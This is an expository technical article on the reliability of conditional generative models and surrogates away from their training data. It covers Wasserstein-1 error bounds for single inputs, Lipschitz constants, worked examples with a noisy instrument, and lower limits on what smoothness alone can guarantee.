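# Reliability of Learned Predictors Far from Their Training Data

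## Conditional models, training distributions and the distance between predictions

A learned predictor is a function that a training procedure fits to examples by adjusting the numbers inside a program until its outputs agree with recorded or simulated answers. Forecasters use such predictors for the weather, engineers use them in place of slow simulations, and physicists use them to infer the cause of a measurement. Training makes a predictor accurate on inputs that resemble the examples. Statistics, approximation theory and machine learning all study how much of that accuracy remains on other inputs, what can be proved about it, and how a user could notice its loss. These fields use some of the same words differently, so a few definitions come first.

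### Recovering a quantity from a noisy measurement

Suppose that a laboratory wants to know a quantity X but can only read an instrument that adds random error. Before any reading, X follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with centre 0 and variance 1. The error follows a bell curve of the same shape, independent of X, and the instrument shows

Y = X + error.

A reading of 2 could come from X = 2 with no error, X = 1 with an error of 1, or X = 0 with an error of 2. This is an inverse problem, in which it is easy to describe how a cause produces a measurement and the task is to infer the cause from the measurement. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) sets out the usual Bayesian treatment, which combines a prior (the distribution of X before the measurement) with a likelihood (the distribution of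 Y for each value of X) to obtain the posterior (the distribution of X after the measurement). For this instrument the posterior has an exact formula, a simple case of one given in *Conditional Generative Models are Provably Robust* (Altekrüger, Hagemann and Steidl, 2023). After a reading y, X follows a bell curve with centre y/2 and variance 1/2. The centre is halfway between the prior's centre and the reading because the prior and the instrument are equally precise.

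A single best guess would often mislead. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a thrown ball that lands 13 metres away. It could have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, but not at one in between, so the average of the plausible angles is implausible.

The readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. If the laboratory trains a model on simulated pairs of X and Y, this is the training distribution, and about 95% of the training readings fall between −2.8 and 2.8.

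### Noise and a condition go in, a sample comes out

A generative model, as Ranganath and Singhal (2026) define it in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, is a procedure that turns random numbers z into new samples resembling the data: x = G(z). A conditional generative model has a second input, the condition, so that x = G(y, z). Hold y fixed, draw z again and again, and the outputs trace out the predicted distribution for that y. For the instrument, a perfect model fits on one line:

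G(y, z) = y/2 + z/√2, with z from a bell curve of centre 0 and variance 1.

With y = 2, a draw of z = 0.5 gives the sample 1.35, and z = −1 gives 0.29.

Google DeepMind's weather model FGN has the same form on a far larger scale. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025), the condition is two successive states of the global atmosphere, the noise is 32 random numbers, and the sample is one possible state six hours later. That sample becomes part of the next condition, and 60 such steps make a 15-day forecast. Forecasts made with different noise form an ensemble, whose spread is used to measure uncertainty.

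One way to build G is as a normalizing flow, which is an invertible network. The model can compute the probability density of any candidate x by mapping x back to its z, taking the density there, and correcting for how much the map stretches space. Training raises the density at the true x for each y. A conditional flow has, in effect, a separate invertible map for every condition. Flows limit the choice of network, because not every architecture is invertible or has a stretching factor that can be computed efficiently.

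Training a diffusion model adds noise to the data little by little until only noise remains, and a network learns the direction in which a noisy point would become more probable (the gradient of the log density, or "score"). Sampling starts from pure noise and runs the process backwards, with the condition as an extra input at every step. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model, works this way. The repeated denoising makes sampling slow. Alet and colleagues report that FGN, which needs one pass through the network per forecast step, produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast, in just under a minute on one chip.

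Flow matching replaces the noisy backward process with a learned velocity. Take a noise point x₀, a data point x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1. Given a condition c, the network v learns to output the velocity x₁ − x₀ at the point (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, which lies on the straight line between x₀ and x₁. To produce a sample, the user starts from fresh noise and solves dx/dt = v(x, t, c) from t = 0 to t = 1. Neither training nor sampling includes a check that c is a sensible condition.

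### Surrogates

A surrogate is a learned model that replaces a slow or expensive simulation, experiment or judgement. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) names climate, turbulence and molecular dynamics as fields where one high-resolution run can take hours, days or months, too long for the millions of runs that an optimisation or uncertainty study may need. A surrogate learns from a limited number of runs and then predicts the results of the rest, often with several orders of magnitude less computation, according to *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025). Its output may be a single number or a whole distribution, so a conditional generative model can also be a surrogate.

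A surrogate takes less computation than its simulator, but it inherits the simulator's faults and adds errors of its own. Nothing built into an optimisation loop keeps it near the inputs of the training runs, either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends using surrogates for the broad search and the original simulator for confirmation.

### Lipschitz constants and the Wasserstein-1 distance

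Any guarantee about an input absent from training needs a limit on how quickly the answer can change between inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in input. For f(x) = 3x it is 3, so inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. The function x² has no such constant on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but between −5 and 5 its constant is 10. Many theorems use local constants like this, valid within a stated radius.

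A conditional model outputs a distribution, so measuring a change in its output requires a distance between distributions. If one distribution is a heap of sand and the other is the shape the heap must take, the Wasserstein-1 distance, or W1, is the smallest average distance the grains must travel. For two bell curves of the same shape whose centres are 2 apart, W1 is 2. Shifting every grain by 2 achieves this, and no smaller average is possible because the mean position must move by 2 and cannot move further than the grains do on average. W1 also depends on spread, so two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2 are about 0.80 apart.

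For the instrument, the posteriors after readings y₁ and y₂ are bell curves of the same width centred on y₁/2 and y₂/2, so their W1 distance is half the difference between the readings. Readings 4 apart give posteriors 2 apart. The posterior therefore has Lipschitz constant 1/2, as does the perfect model G. Altekrüger and colleagues prove more generally that if a model's output moves by at most L per unit change of condition for each fixed draw of noise, then its predicted distribution moves by at most L per unit in W1. This holds because W1 is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing samples from the two distributions, and pairing samples that share the same noise is one of those ways.

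The true posterior can be much steeper than this. Suppose instead that X is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and that the instrument's error has standard deviation 0.1. A reading of −0.01 then gives +1 a probability of 12%, and a reading of +0.01 gives it 88%. Changing the reading by 0.02 therefore moves 76% of the probability a distance of 2, so the W1 distance between the two posteriors is 1.52. The posterior still varies continuously, but its Lipschitz constant is 100, two hundred times that of the first example. A more precise instrument would make the constant larger.

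### Average error and pointwise error

The pointwise error of a model at a condition y is the W1 distance between its predicted distribution and the true posterior for that y. The average error is the mean of the pointwise errors over the training distribution. Training optimizes averages. For example, FGN's training score is a mean over examples, places and weather variables. Altekrüger and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, the usual training losses for flows and diffusion models control the average W1 error. But the laboratory has one reading, and in a continuous distribution any single reading has probability zero, so its error adds nothing to the average.

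A model's pointwise error can be much larger than its average error. Suppose a model of the instrument is perfect for readings from −6 to 6 but returns the posterior for y = 0 for any reading outside that range. About one reading in 45,000 falls outside it. Just above 6, the predicted centre is 0 instead of 3, a pointwise error of 3, or more than four standard deviations of the posterior. The average error is 0.00007. About four in five test sets of 10,000 fresh readings would contain no affected reading.

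This model jumps at 6, which a bound on its Lipschitz constant would rule out. A theorem for single inputs assumes such a bound, and the strength of its guarantee depends on the density of the training data.

Calibration checks can miss the same kind of fault. One common check counts how often the true value falls inside a model's stated intervals across many simulated measurements. Deistler and colleagues point out that a model that always returns the prior will pass this check. For the instrument, the prior's central 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64 and contains X in 90% of all cases, but the probability that X lies in that interval is 98% after a reading of 0 and 31% after a reading of 4.

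*L-C2ST* (Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues, 2023) tests a model at one observation at a time. It trains a classifier on simulated pairs to distinguish the model's samples from true ones, then examines the classifier's outputs at the observation of interest. The model passes if the classifier cannot separate the two kinds of sample there. This improves on a global check, but the classifier also learns from simulated data, so it has few examples in the same places as the model.

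### Three senses of "far from the data"

Extrapolation means prediction at inputs where the training distribution has little or no probability. Low probability and zero probability require different mathematics.

An input may be far from the training data in the sense that it lies where the training density is low. The density of training readings at 6 is about 8,100 times lower than at 0, but it is still positive, as a bell curve is everywhere. A large enough training set would therefore contain readings near 6. The theorem for single inputs uses this sense.

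An input may instead lie outside the region that the data cover. If the laboratory discards every training reading beyond ±3, a reading of 6 is outside the region, and more data collected under the same rule will never reach it. Experiments often use this sense because it is easy to control. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) raises one parameter at a time past its training maximum and measures extrapolation as a percentage of the training range. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, train on a cube and prove error bounds for a larger box around it. The bounds hold for any distribution of test inputs inside the box.

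With many inputs, the edge of the region becomes hard to place. One standard choice is the convex hull, which for points on a plane is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this works badly in high dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in 100 dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only once the training set holds about 11 trillion points. When they reduced the images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to 30 numbers each, only 22% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. Since image models perform well on such test sets, being outside the hull is a poor sign of error. Being inside it is also weak evidence that a prediction is reliable. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022)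 notes that a hull can contain large areas with no training data, and prefers to define the region by density.

Finally, an input may lie off the surface that contains all valid inputs. If the instrument has a second display that repeats the first, every training input is a pair (y, y), and these pairs form a diagonal line in the plane. A loose cable might produce the input (1, −1). Each number is ordinary on its own, but the pair is far from the line, and training cannot determine the right response to it. For example, three models might centre their predictions on half the first number, half the second, and a quarter of the sum. They agree on every training pair, but at (1, −1) their centres are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.

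Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, uses "extrapolation" for prediction further along the line containing the data and "hyperpolation" for prediction off that line. Engineers usually call both extrapolation. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, define extrapolation only by whether a condition lies off the surface of valid conditions. They argue that a flow matching model, whose learned velocity changes smoothly with the condition, will turn an invalid condition into a plausible sample with no visible sign of error. When the surface is curved, a point can be off it and still be inside the convex hull. If the valid inputs form a circle, for example, its centre is such a point.

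Theorems, experiments and detection scores (numbers meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs) do not all use the same sense of distance, so applying a result about one sense to another requires an argument. A prediction can also be correct for an input that is far from the training data in any of these senses. The formula y/2 + z/√2 is as correct for a reading of 60 as for a reading of 0, but at 60 the laboratory cannot tell from its training data whether it has that formula or the model that ignores everything beyond 6.

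## A theorem for a single input, and how it weakens where data are sparse

A single reading adds nothing to the average error, but a region of readings does, so a guarantee for one reading has to depend on the readings around it. The mathematician Björn Sprungk asked whether conditional generative models have guarantees of this kind, and Altekrüger and colleagues proved a theorem in response. It mainly requires that the model and the posterior change smoothly with the reading, and that the training distribution has some density at that reading.

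### The theorem

Let the condition y be a list of n measured numbers. The theorem limits the pointwise error at y using five quantities:

- L, the Lipschitz constant of the generator in the condition, for any fixed draw of noise.
- C, the Lipschitz constant of the true posterior, measured in W1.
- e, the average error.
- a, the density of the training distribution at y.
- K, the steepest slope of that density anywhere.

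L and C only have to hold for conditions no further from the origin than y itself, plus a margin of a/(2K). If e is small enough, the pointwise error at y is at most

(1 + 1/n) · (L + C)^(n/(n+1)) · (2n/(S·a))^(1/(n+1)) · e^(1/(n+1)),

where S is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions (2 for n = 1, π for n = 2). For a single measured number this shortens to 2·√((L + C)·e/a). Reducing the average error a hundredfold therefore improves the guarantee tenfold, and moving to a reading where the density is a hundred times lower makes it ten times worse.

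How small e must be also depends on the density. For n = 1, the formula requires e to be at most (L + C)·a³/(4K²), which falls with the cube of the density. Altekrüger and colleagues conclude that users cannot generally expect a good guarantee where the density is close to zero, and they link this to reports of flows behaving unstably on unfamiliar measurements.

### The proof, step by step

The proof uses a ball of radius r around the reading y. For a single measured number, this is the interval from y − r to y + r.

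The training density is a at the ball's centre and changes by at most K per unit of distance, so it is at least a/2 everywhere within a distance a/(2K) of the centre. If r is no larger than a/(2K), the ball contains a training probability of at least S·rⁿ·a/2, which is its volume, S·rⁿ, times the lower bound on the density, a/2.

The ball must then contain a condition ŷ where the model's error is at most e divided by the ball's probability. If the error were larger than this throughout the ball, the ball alone would contribute more than e to the average. For example, if the average error is 0.001 and the ball contains 2% of the training distribution, some condition in the ball has an error of at most 0.05. The exact location of ŷ is unknown, but it lies within r of y.

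Smoothness carries the small error from ŷ to y. Moving the condition by at most r moves the model's distribution by at most L·r and the true posterior by at most C·r. At worst they move in opposite directions, which widens the gap between them by (L + C)·r. Adding the two parts gives

error at y ≤ (L + C)·r + 2e/(S·rⁿ·a).

A small ball keeps the first term low but contains little probability, which makes the second term large. The value of r that minimises the sum gives the theorem's formula if it is at most a/(2K). Otherwise the best available choice is r = a/(2K), a case Altekrüger and colleagues discuss in a remark. The bound then no longer contains e^(1/(n+1)), but its first term stays the same however well the model is trained.

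If L stays bounded while training drives e to zero, the error goes to zero at every reading with positive density, however low.

### A simpler form

The density a and the slope K enter the proof only as a way of estimating the ball's probability. Keeping that probability as it is, and writing it P(r), gives a shorter bound from the same steps:

error at y ≤ (L + C)·r + e/P(r), for any r with P(r) above zero.

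This version doesn't require the training distribution to have a density, so it also covers distributions that stop abruptly or lie on a surface. If the laboratory discards all readings beyond ±3, a ball around 6 contains training data only when its radius exceeds 3. The bound at 6 is therefore always above 3(L + C), even for a model with no error on the training distribution. For the instrument with two displays, the input (1, −1) is 1.41 from the nearest possible training pair, so the bound there is at least 1.41(L + C).

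### A worked example

Suppose the readings follow a standard normal distribution, L and C are both 1, and the average error is 0.001. The steepest slope of this density is 0.242, at ±1. The table gives each bound at the allowed radius that makes it tightest.

| Reading | Training density | Simpler form | Published bound | Largest error the assumptions allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
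| 2 | 0.054 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0044 | 0.92 | 25 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.000000006 | 6.7 | 13 trillion | 6.2 |

The last column shows how much of the growth no better proof could remove. It gives the height of an error that peaks at the reading in question, falls on both sides by 2 per unit (the steepest slope L + C allows) until it reaches zero, and averages exactly 0.001. A higher peak would break one of the assumptions. A real model could reach this height if, near the reading, the true posterior's centre shifted one way and the model's centre shifted the other way, each with slope 1.

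Between 0 and 3, this largest possible error grows about ninefold, from 0.07 to 0.65. It grows because data are sparse near 3, so a peak there covers few training readings and can be taller without raising the average. The published bound grows about 174-fold over the same distance, and the remaining factor of about 19 comes from the proof.

Most of that factor comes from K, because the theorem applies the density's steepest slope everywhere. The density is steepest at 1, where it is about 18 times as steep as at 3. This limits the ball around 3 to a radius of 0.009, although the density stays above half its value at 3 as far as 3.22. With a radius of 0.22, the published argument would give a bound of 1.5 instead of 25. Using the ball's actual probability, which also allows a slightly larger ball, lowers the bound to 0.92.

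The theorem's main formula stops applying just beyond a reading of 2.05. At 3, it would apply only if the average error were below 0.0000007. Altekrüger and colleagues also give a version that holds for every e up to 1, but it uses a smaller radius than necessary and gives 0.15 at 0, 5.3 at 2 and about 780 at 3.

At 6 the published bound has no practical meaning. The simpler form still gives a finite answer because its best ball has a radius of 3.1 and so reaches back to 2.9, where there are training readings. Beyond that point each extra unit of distance adds about 2 to the simpler form, whereas the published bound grows roughly like exp(y²). (The exponential function is written exp throughout, because e stands for the average error.)

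Even 6.7 is a poor guarantee. Since C is 1, the posterior for a reading of 6 is at most 6 away from the posterior for a reading of 0. Always reporting the posterior for 0 would therefore give a better guarantee at 6 than the trained model does. The model may be exactly right at 6, but the bound would still be 6.7.

### Many measured numbers

The exponent 1/(n+1) makes the guarantee weaken quickly as the condition includes more numbers. To halve the factor e^(1/(n+1)), the average error must fall by a factor of 2^(n+1), which is 4 for one number, 2,048 for ten, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. This happens because the volume of the ball shrinks like rⁿ. In high dimensions a small ball contains almost no probability, so the model can be very wrong inside it with little effect on the average.

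This can be too pessimistic for structured data. If the training conditions lie evenly on a smooth d-dimensional surface, a small ball centred on the surface has probability proportional to r^d. The simpler form then gives the exponent 1/(d+1), however many numbers the instrument displays. A hundred sensors that all respond to two underlying causes would count as about two dimensions. A condition off the surface gains less, because the ball around it must first be large enough to reach the surface.

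### Perturbed measurements

A corollary by Altekrüger and colleagues bounds the error when the measurement is changed, deliberately or by accident. Suppose an attacker changes the correct reading y by at most B, choosing the change that moves the model's output as far as possible from the posterior for y. The resulting error is at most C·B plus the theorem's bound at the changed reading.

The term C·B remains even for a perfect model, because a perfect model given the wrong reading returns the posterior for that reading. The other term depends on the value of the shifted reading. In the worked example, using the simpler form, shifting a reading from 2 to 1 gives a bound of 1 + 0.13, and shifting it from 2 to 3 gives 1 + 0.92. The guarantee is therefore weaker for a shift away from the data than for an equal shift toward it.

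### From the training loss to the average error

The theorem assumes the average W1 error is known, but most models are trained on some other loss. A conditional flow minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much probability the model fails to place where the true posterior has it. A small divergence implies a small W1 distance if all outputs lie in a region of limited size. If the divergence is 0.02, at most 10% of the probability is misplaced, so in a region 10 units across the W1 distance is at most 1. Altekrüger and colleagues acknowledge that this bound does not strictly apply to a flow, whose outputs are not confined to such a region, but they expect it to hold in practice because a flow's density falls off exponentially.

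They checked this on a two-dimensional problem with a six-cluster prior and an exact posterior. Over 100,000 training steps, the average W1 error fell along with the loss. They estimated that average from 30 readings, which is enough to show the trend but gives little information about rare readings.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network, the critic, which learns to distinguish real samples from generated ones. In the Wasserstein version, the critic must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the largest possible gap between such a critic's average outputs on the two sets of samples is their W1 distance. With a perfect critic, the loss therefore equals the average error. An imperfect critic gives a smaller gap, so the loss understates the error.

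For diffusion models, the relevant distance is W2, the square root of an average squared distance, which is never smaller than W1. The average squared W2 error is at most a constant times the sum of the training loss and the remaining difference between fully noised data and pure noise. The constant depends on how steeply the true score changes, and Altekrüger and colleagues assume that this steepness is bounded.

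These results show that better training lowers e, but they seldom give its value. For example, a flow's loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends on the unknown posteriors. Measuring e directly requires samples from the true posterior at many conditions, and the model is needed most when those samples are hard to draw.

### The posterior's constant C

The theorem takes C from *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Sprungk, 2019). That paper shows that a finite C exists within any fixed distance of the origin if the log-likelihood changes at a limited rate with the measurement reading, as it does when the noise is normally distributed. The proof needs only the existence of C, but calculating a number from the theorem requires the value of C.

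Sprungk's general bounds contain explicit constants and divide by a power of the evidence, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. When the noise is added to the signal, the evidence is proportional to the density of the reading, so the bounds on the posterior's sensitivity are largest for rare readings.

Such constants can be loose. For the instrument with normal prior and normal error, the posterior has Lipschitz constant 1/2, but Sprungk's W1 constant works out to 2·√(y² + 1)·exp(y² + 1), which is about 5.4 at a reading of 0, 660 at 2 and 139,000 at 3. Sprungk describes the results as more qualitative than quantitative.

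Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, proved lower bounds that also grow as the evidence shrinks, so in general the sensitivity itself must increase, not just the upper bounds on it. Their result concerns changes to the prior or to the log-likelihood as a whole. Changing a reading alters the log-likelihood in one particular way, which need not be harmful, as the constant 1/2 shows.

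In other problems, sparse data and a sensitive posterior do occur together. In the example where X is either −1 or +1, the posterior's constant is 100 at a reading of 0. Almost all readings fall near −1 or +1, and the density at 0 is below 10⁻²¹, so the posterior changes fastest where training provides almost no examples. Cvetković and Lie note that such constants are often difficult to evaluate or take a lot of computation.

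More recent theory often starts by assuming that such a constant exists. *Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026) studies methods that update a set of simulated states with new observations. It assumes that the true conditional distribution moves by at most a finite constant times the change in condition raised to a power β, with β between 0 and 1. It leaves the constant unspecified and requires the inequality only for conditions that can occur. The proof for single inputs extends to this case if C·r becomes C·r^β. With β = 1/2 and C = 1, a change of 0.01 in the condition then allows a change of up to 0.1 in the posterior.

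*Minimax Rates for Conditional Generative Learning under Wasserstein Loss* (2026) also works with conditional distributions that vary smoothly. The Lipschitz constant is available in one of its numerical examples because that example starts from a formula for the true distribution. *Error Analysis of Bayesian Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2026) instead uses a generative model only for the prior. Its error bounds also contain Lipschitz and posterior stability constants.

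### The generator's constant L

Unlike C, the constant L belongs to a network the user already has, but it is still hard to find because it is a maximum over all conditions in a region and all draws of noise. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (Eguchi, 2026) explains a standard upper limit, which is the product of every layer's largest stretching factor. For twenty layers that can each double a distance, this limit is about a million. L is usually smaller than the limit, because the directions that one layer stretches most are rarely the ones that the next layer stretches most. With normally distributed noise, there may be no finite maximum, since the noise can be arbitrarily large. Altekrüger and colleagues therefore cut off the extreme noise and add a small correction to the bound.

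A designer can force L to be small, but this may make the model inaccurate. The posterior of the two-valued X changes by 1.52 between readings of −0.01 and +0.01. The prediction of a model with L = 1 can change by only 0.02, so its error must be at least 0.75 at one of the two readings. Altekrüger and colleagues show that as models approach the true posterior, their predicted distributions come to change at the same rate as the posterior.

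A small L is also no evidence of accuracy, since a model that returns the same distribution for every condition has L = 0. *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer* (2026) proves a stability result for the learned generator and describes it as a regularity property, separate from any guarantee of calibrated uncertainty.

### How a constant compounds along the generation path

A flow matching model produces a sample by following its learned velocity from time 0 to time 1, so a small difference early on can grow. If the velocity has Lipschitz constant ρ in the position, two paths a distance d apart separate at a speed of at most ρ·d. By Grönwall's inequality, the gap at time 1 is then at most exp(ρ) times its initial size. It reaches this bound if the paths separate at the maximum rate throughout.

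A change in the condition acts along the whole path. Let the velocity have Lipschitz constant ρ_c in the condition. Two paths that start from the same noise under conditions one unit apart begin with no gap, but the difference in conditions pushes them apart at a speed of up to ρ_c at every moment, and each push then grows at the rate ρ. By time 1 the gap is at most

ρ_c · (exp(ρ) − 1)/ρ,

which can serve as L in the theorem. With ρ_c = 1, it is 6.4 for ρ = 3 and about 2,200 for ρ = 10.

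*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026) proves a bound for this situation and shows that some velocity field attains it. It also shows by example that the Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it limits how fast two paths can separate or approach each other but doesn't determine which happens. The velocities ρx and −ρx have the same constant, but the first multiplies an initial gap by exp(ρ) and the second by exp(−ρ). For ρ = 3, these factors are about 20 and 0.05.

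Errors in the learned velocity grow in the same way. An error made at time t can grow by a factor of up to exp(ρ(1 − t)) by the end of the path. With ρ = 3, this limit is about 20 for an error made at the start and 4.5 for one made halfway through. Eguchi measured the growth in a model trained on data with outliers. Near the outliers, small displacements of the starting noise grew more than fourfold by the end. After training with spectral normalisation, which limits the largest stretching factor of each layer, the growth stayed low everywhere.

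When a model's outputs are fed back in as conditions for the next forecast step, errors compound a second time, from step to step. *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation* (Chen and Deng, 2026) analyses this for simulations of fluids and other physical systems. If each step can multiply the existing error by up to Λ and adds a new error, the bound on the total error after s steps weights the oldest error by Λ^(s−1). With Λ = 1.2 and a new error of 0.01 per step, the bound reaches 1.9 after 20 steps. With Λ = 0.9 and the same new error, it never exceeds 0.1.

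Chen and Deng point out that growth is possible but not inevitable when the factor is above 1. Their stability theorem assumes a factor below 1, but they do not measure the factor. Adding noise to the inputs during training lowered their model's error after ten steps from 23.5% to 18.3%, which supports the method but does not verify the assumption.

### Computed bounds and observed differences

In *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) numerically evaluate a Grönwall-type bound that Benton and colleagues proved in 2023. They use face-generating models trained on all or selected parts of a collection of 28,000 photographs. The bound limits the W2 distance between a model's whole distribution and the true one. It multiplies the typical error of the learned velocity by the exponential of the velocity's Lipschitz constant summed over the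 path.

The exponential factor was 24.29. The bound was about 1,470 for the model trained on all the photographs and between 1,500 and 1,520 for models trained on half of them. Comparing two models requires adding their bounds, which gives about 3,020 for a typical pair.

In practice, the models behaved very similarly. Starting from the same noise, a model trained on half the photographs and the model trained on all of them produced faces with an average similarity of 0.79 to 0.83 on a face-recognition measure, compared with 0.37 for unrelated faces. The bound is instead a distance in the compressed image space where the models work. In another of the paper's calculations, exact flow paths from unrelated noise were about 80 apart on average in that space. The bound for a single model is 18 times that distance, so it would permit errors far larger than the difference between two unrelated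 faces.

The bounds did not rank the models by image quality either. Briq and colleagues explain that a model with a larger bound can have a smaller error, because each error may lie anywhere below its limit. The bound increased clearly only once, to about 1,700, when they removed half of the clusters of similar photographs from the training set. It therefore responded to a large gap in the data, and removing whole groups of faces also changed the generated images.

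The exponential factor only partly explains why the bound is loose. Dividing the bound of 1,470 by this factor, 24.29, leaves a velocity error of about 60, which Briq and colleagues measured against the exact solution for the training photographs. A model that matched this solution perfectly would only reproduce those photographs, so some of the measured error comes from the network's ability to generate new faces. The exponential factor may also be too small for a strict guarantee, because it uses a median of the measured steepness instead of the upper limit the theorem requires.

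## What smoothness alone cannot guarantee far from the data

Some of the upper bounds for a single input are very loose, but a better proof can recover only part of the strength the guarantee loses far from the data. If a user knows only how smooth the true function is, many different functions fit the same training data, and no learning method can be close to all of them.

### A band of possible values

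Suppose a quantity f(x) has a known Lipschitz constant of C = 2. A laboratory measures f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1 without error and needs to predict f(4). Since 4 is 3 away from 1, f can rise or fall by at most 6 from its value at 1, so f(4) must lie between −5 and 7. The measurement at 0 only limits f(4) to between −8 and 8, so it doesn't narrow the range.

With measured values yᵢ at points xᵢ, the same reasoning gives limits at every x:

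highest possible value = the smallest of yᵢ + C·|x − xᵢ|

lowest possible value = the largest of yᵢ − C·|x − xᵢ|

These limits are called the McShane–Whitney envelopes, named after Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney, who published such constructions in 1934. Each envelope is a function with Lipschitz constant C that passes through every measurement, so either could be the true function, and the band between them cannot be narrower.

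Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, show that the best prediction is the middle of the band, which is 1 in this example and could be wrong by as much as 6. To prove that no method can guarantee a smaller error, they use a "fooling function" equal to C times the distance to the nearest measured point. This function and its negative are both zero at every measured point, so a learner must make the same predictions for both. At any x, its prediction is therefore wrong by at least C times that distance for one of them.

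Other reasonable predictions have a weaker guarantee. A straight line through the two measurements gives f(4) = 4, which could be off by as much as 9. Krieg and Ullrich show that any function that fits the data and satisfies the Lipschitz bound has a worst-case error of at most twice the best possible.

Between two measurements, the band's half-width can be less than C times the distance to the nearest one, because the measurements limit it from both sides. At 0.5, for example, the band runs only from 0 to 1. Beyond the last measurement, all the data lie on one side, and with a single input the half-width is exactly C times the distance to that measurement. For n evenly spaced points around a circle of circumference 1, the worst error is C/(2n), so doubling the data halves it. But a million more measurements between 0 and 1 would leave the band at 4 unchanged.

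Measurement noise widens the band further. If each value may be off by 0.1, the range at 4 becomes −5.1 to 7.1. In *Learning the Maximum of a Hölder Function from Inexact Data*, Foucart (2025) proves that the midpoint of the possible values is still the best answer when the data are inexact. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) constructs a sparse neural network that computes the midpoint of the two envelopes.

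A prediction at 4 may be wrong by less than 6. That figure is the worst case over all functions that fit the data, and an application often has only one function to approximate, as Krieg and Ullrich point out. But the worst case is still the best guarantee a user can have with the available knowledge.

### Two families of posteriors

The argument carries over to models that predict distributions. Suppose the laboratory with the noisy instrument discards all readings beyond ±3. From training it learns that, for readings y within this range, the posterior is a bell curve centred on y/2. It also knows that the posterior has Lipschitz constant C = 2, but not the formula behind it.

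Two families of bell curves, A and B, then fit everything the laboratory knows. They have the same width and are identical up to a reading of 3, where the centre is 1.5. Beyond 3 their centres drift apart:

A: centre = 1.5 + 2(y − 3)

B: centre = 1.5 − 2(y − 3)

At a reading of 6, the centres are 7.5 and −4.5, so the two posteriors are 12 apart in W1. The distances from any distribution a model predicts there to the two posteriors must add up to at least 12, so at least one of them is 6 or more. This equals C times the distance from the data, 2 × 3. The result holds for every architecture, every training loss and any number of examples, because the training pairs have the same distribution under both families.

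A model attains this limit if it returns the posterior for a reading of 3 whenever the reading is above 3. Its error at 6 is then at most 6 for any posterior with constant 2. At a reading of 6, the bound from the proof for single inputs stays above 3(L + C), even for a model with no training error. No method can remove the 3C term, but holding the prediction constant beyond the data removes the 3L term, which comes from changes in the model's own prediction there.

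If the training density is low but not zero, the number of examples matters. Suppose the laboratory keeps all its readings and the two families separate only beyond 5. About one reading in 4,900 is above 5, so a training set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none. Then the data cannot distinguish A from B, and the error at 6 is at least 2 for one of them. A million pairs would include about 200 readings above 5.

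### C is a property of the world

The constant C describes how the measured quantity relates to the reading, so it cannot be found by inspecting the trained network. Knowing that L is small does not replace knowing C, because the rule that holds its prediction constant beyond 3 has a slope of zero there and can still be wrong by 6.

When C is estimated from data, samples from only part of the input space can support a lower confidence bound but not an upper one, because C is a maximum over the whole space (*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, 2026). *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies a rule that uses the smallest constant consistent with the data. For the measurements f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, this constant is 1, which gives a range of −2 to 4 for f(4) instead of −5 to 7. The narrower range relies on f being no steeper beyond the measurements than between them.

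Such an estimate can be far too low. In the example where X is either −1 or +1, the posterior's constant of 100 applies only near a reading of 0, where almost no readings fall. Even if the laboratory knew the posterior's exact values at 10,000 training readings, the smallest constant consistent with those values would almost certainly be below 2.

### The cost of forcing the constant to be small

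Designers often limit a network's Lipschitz constant to stabilise training or make the model more robust. A generator takes a condition and noise as inputs, so it has two such constants, L for the condition and M for the noise. Limiting how much each layer can stretch its input restricts both. A small L keeps the prediction from following a steep posterior, and a small M makes it hard to produce a distribution with several separate peaks, or modes.

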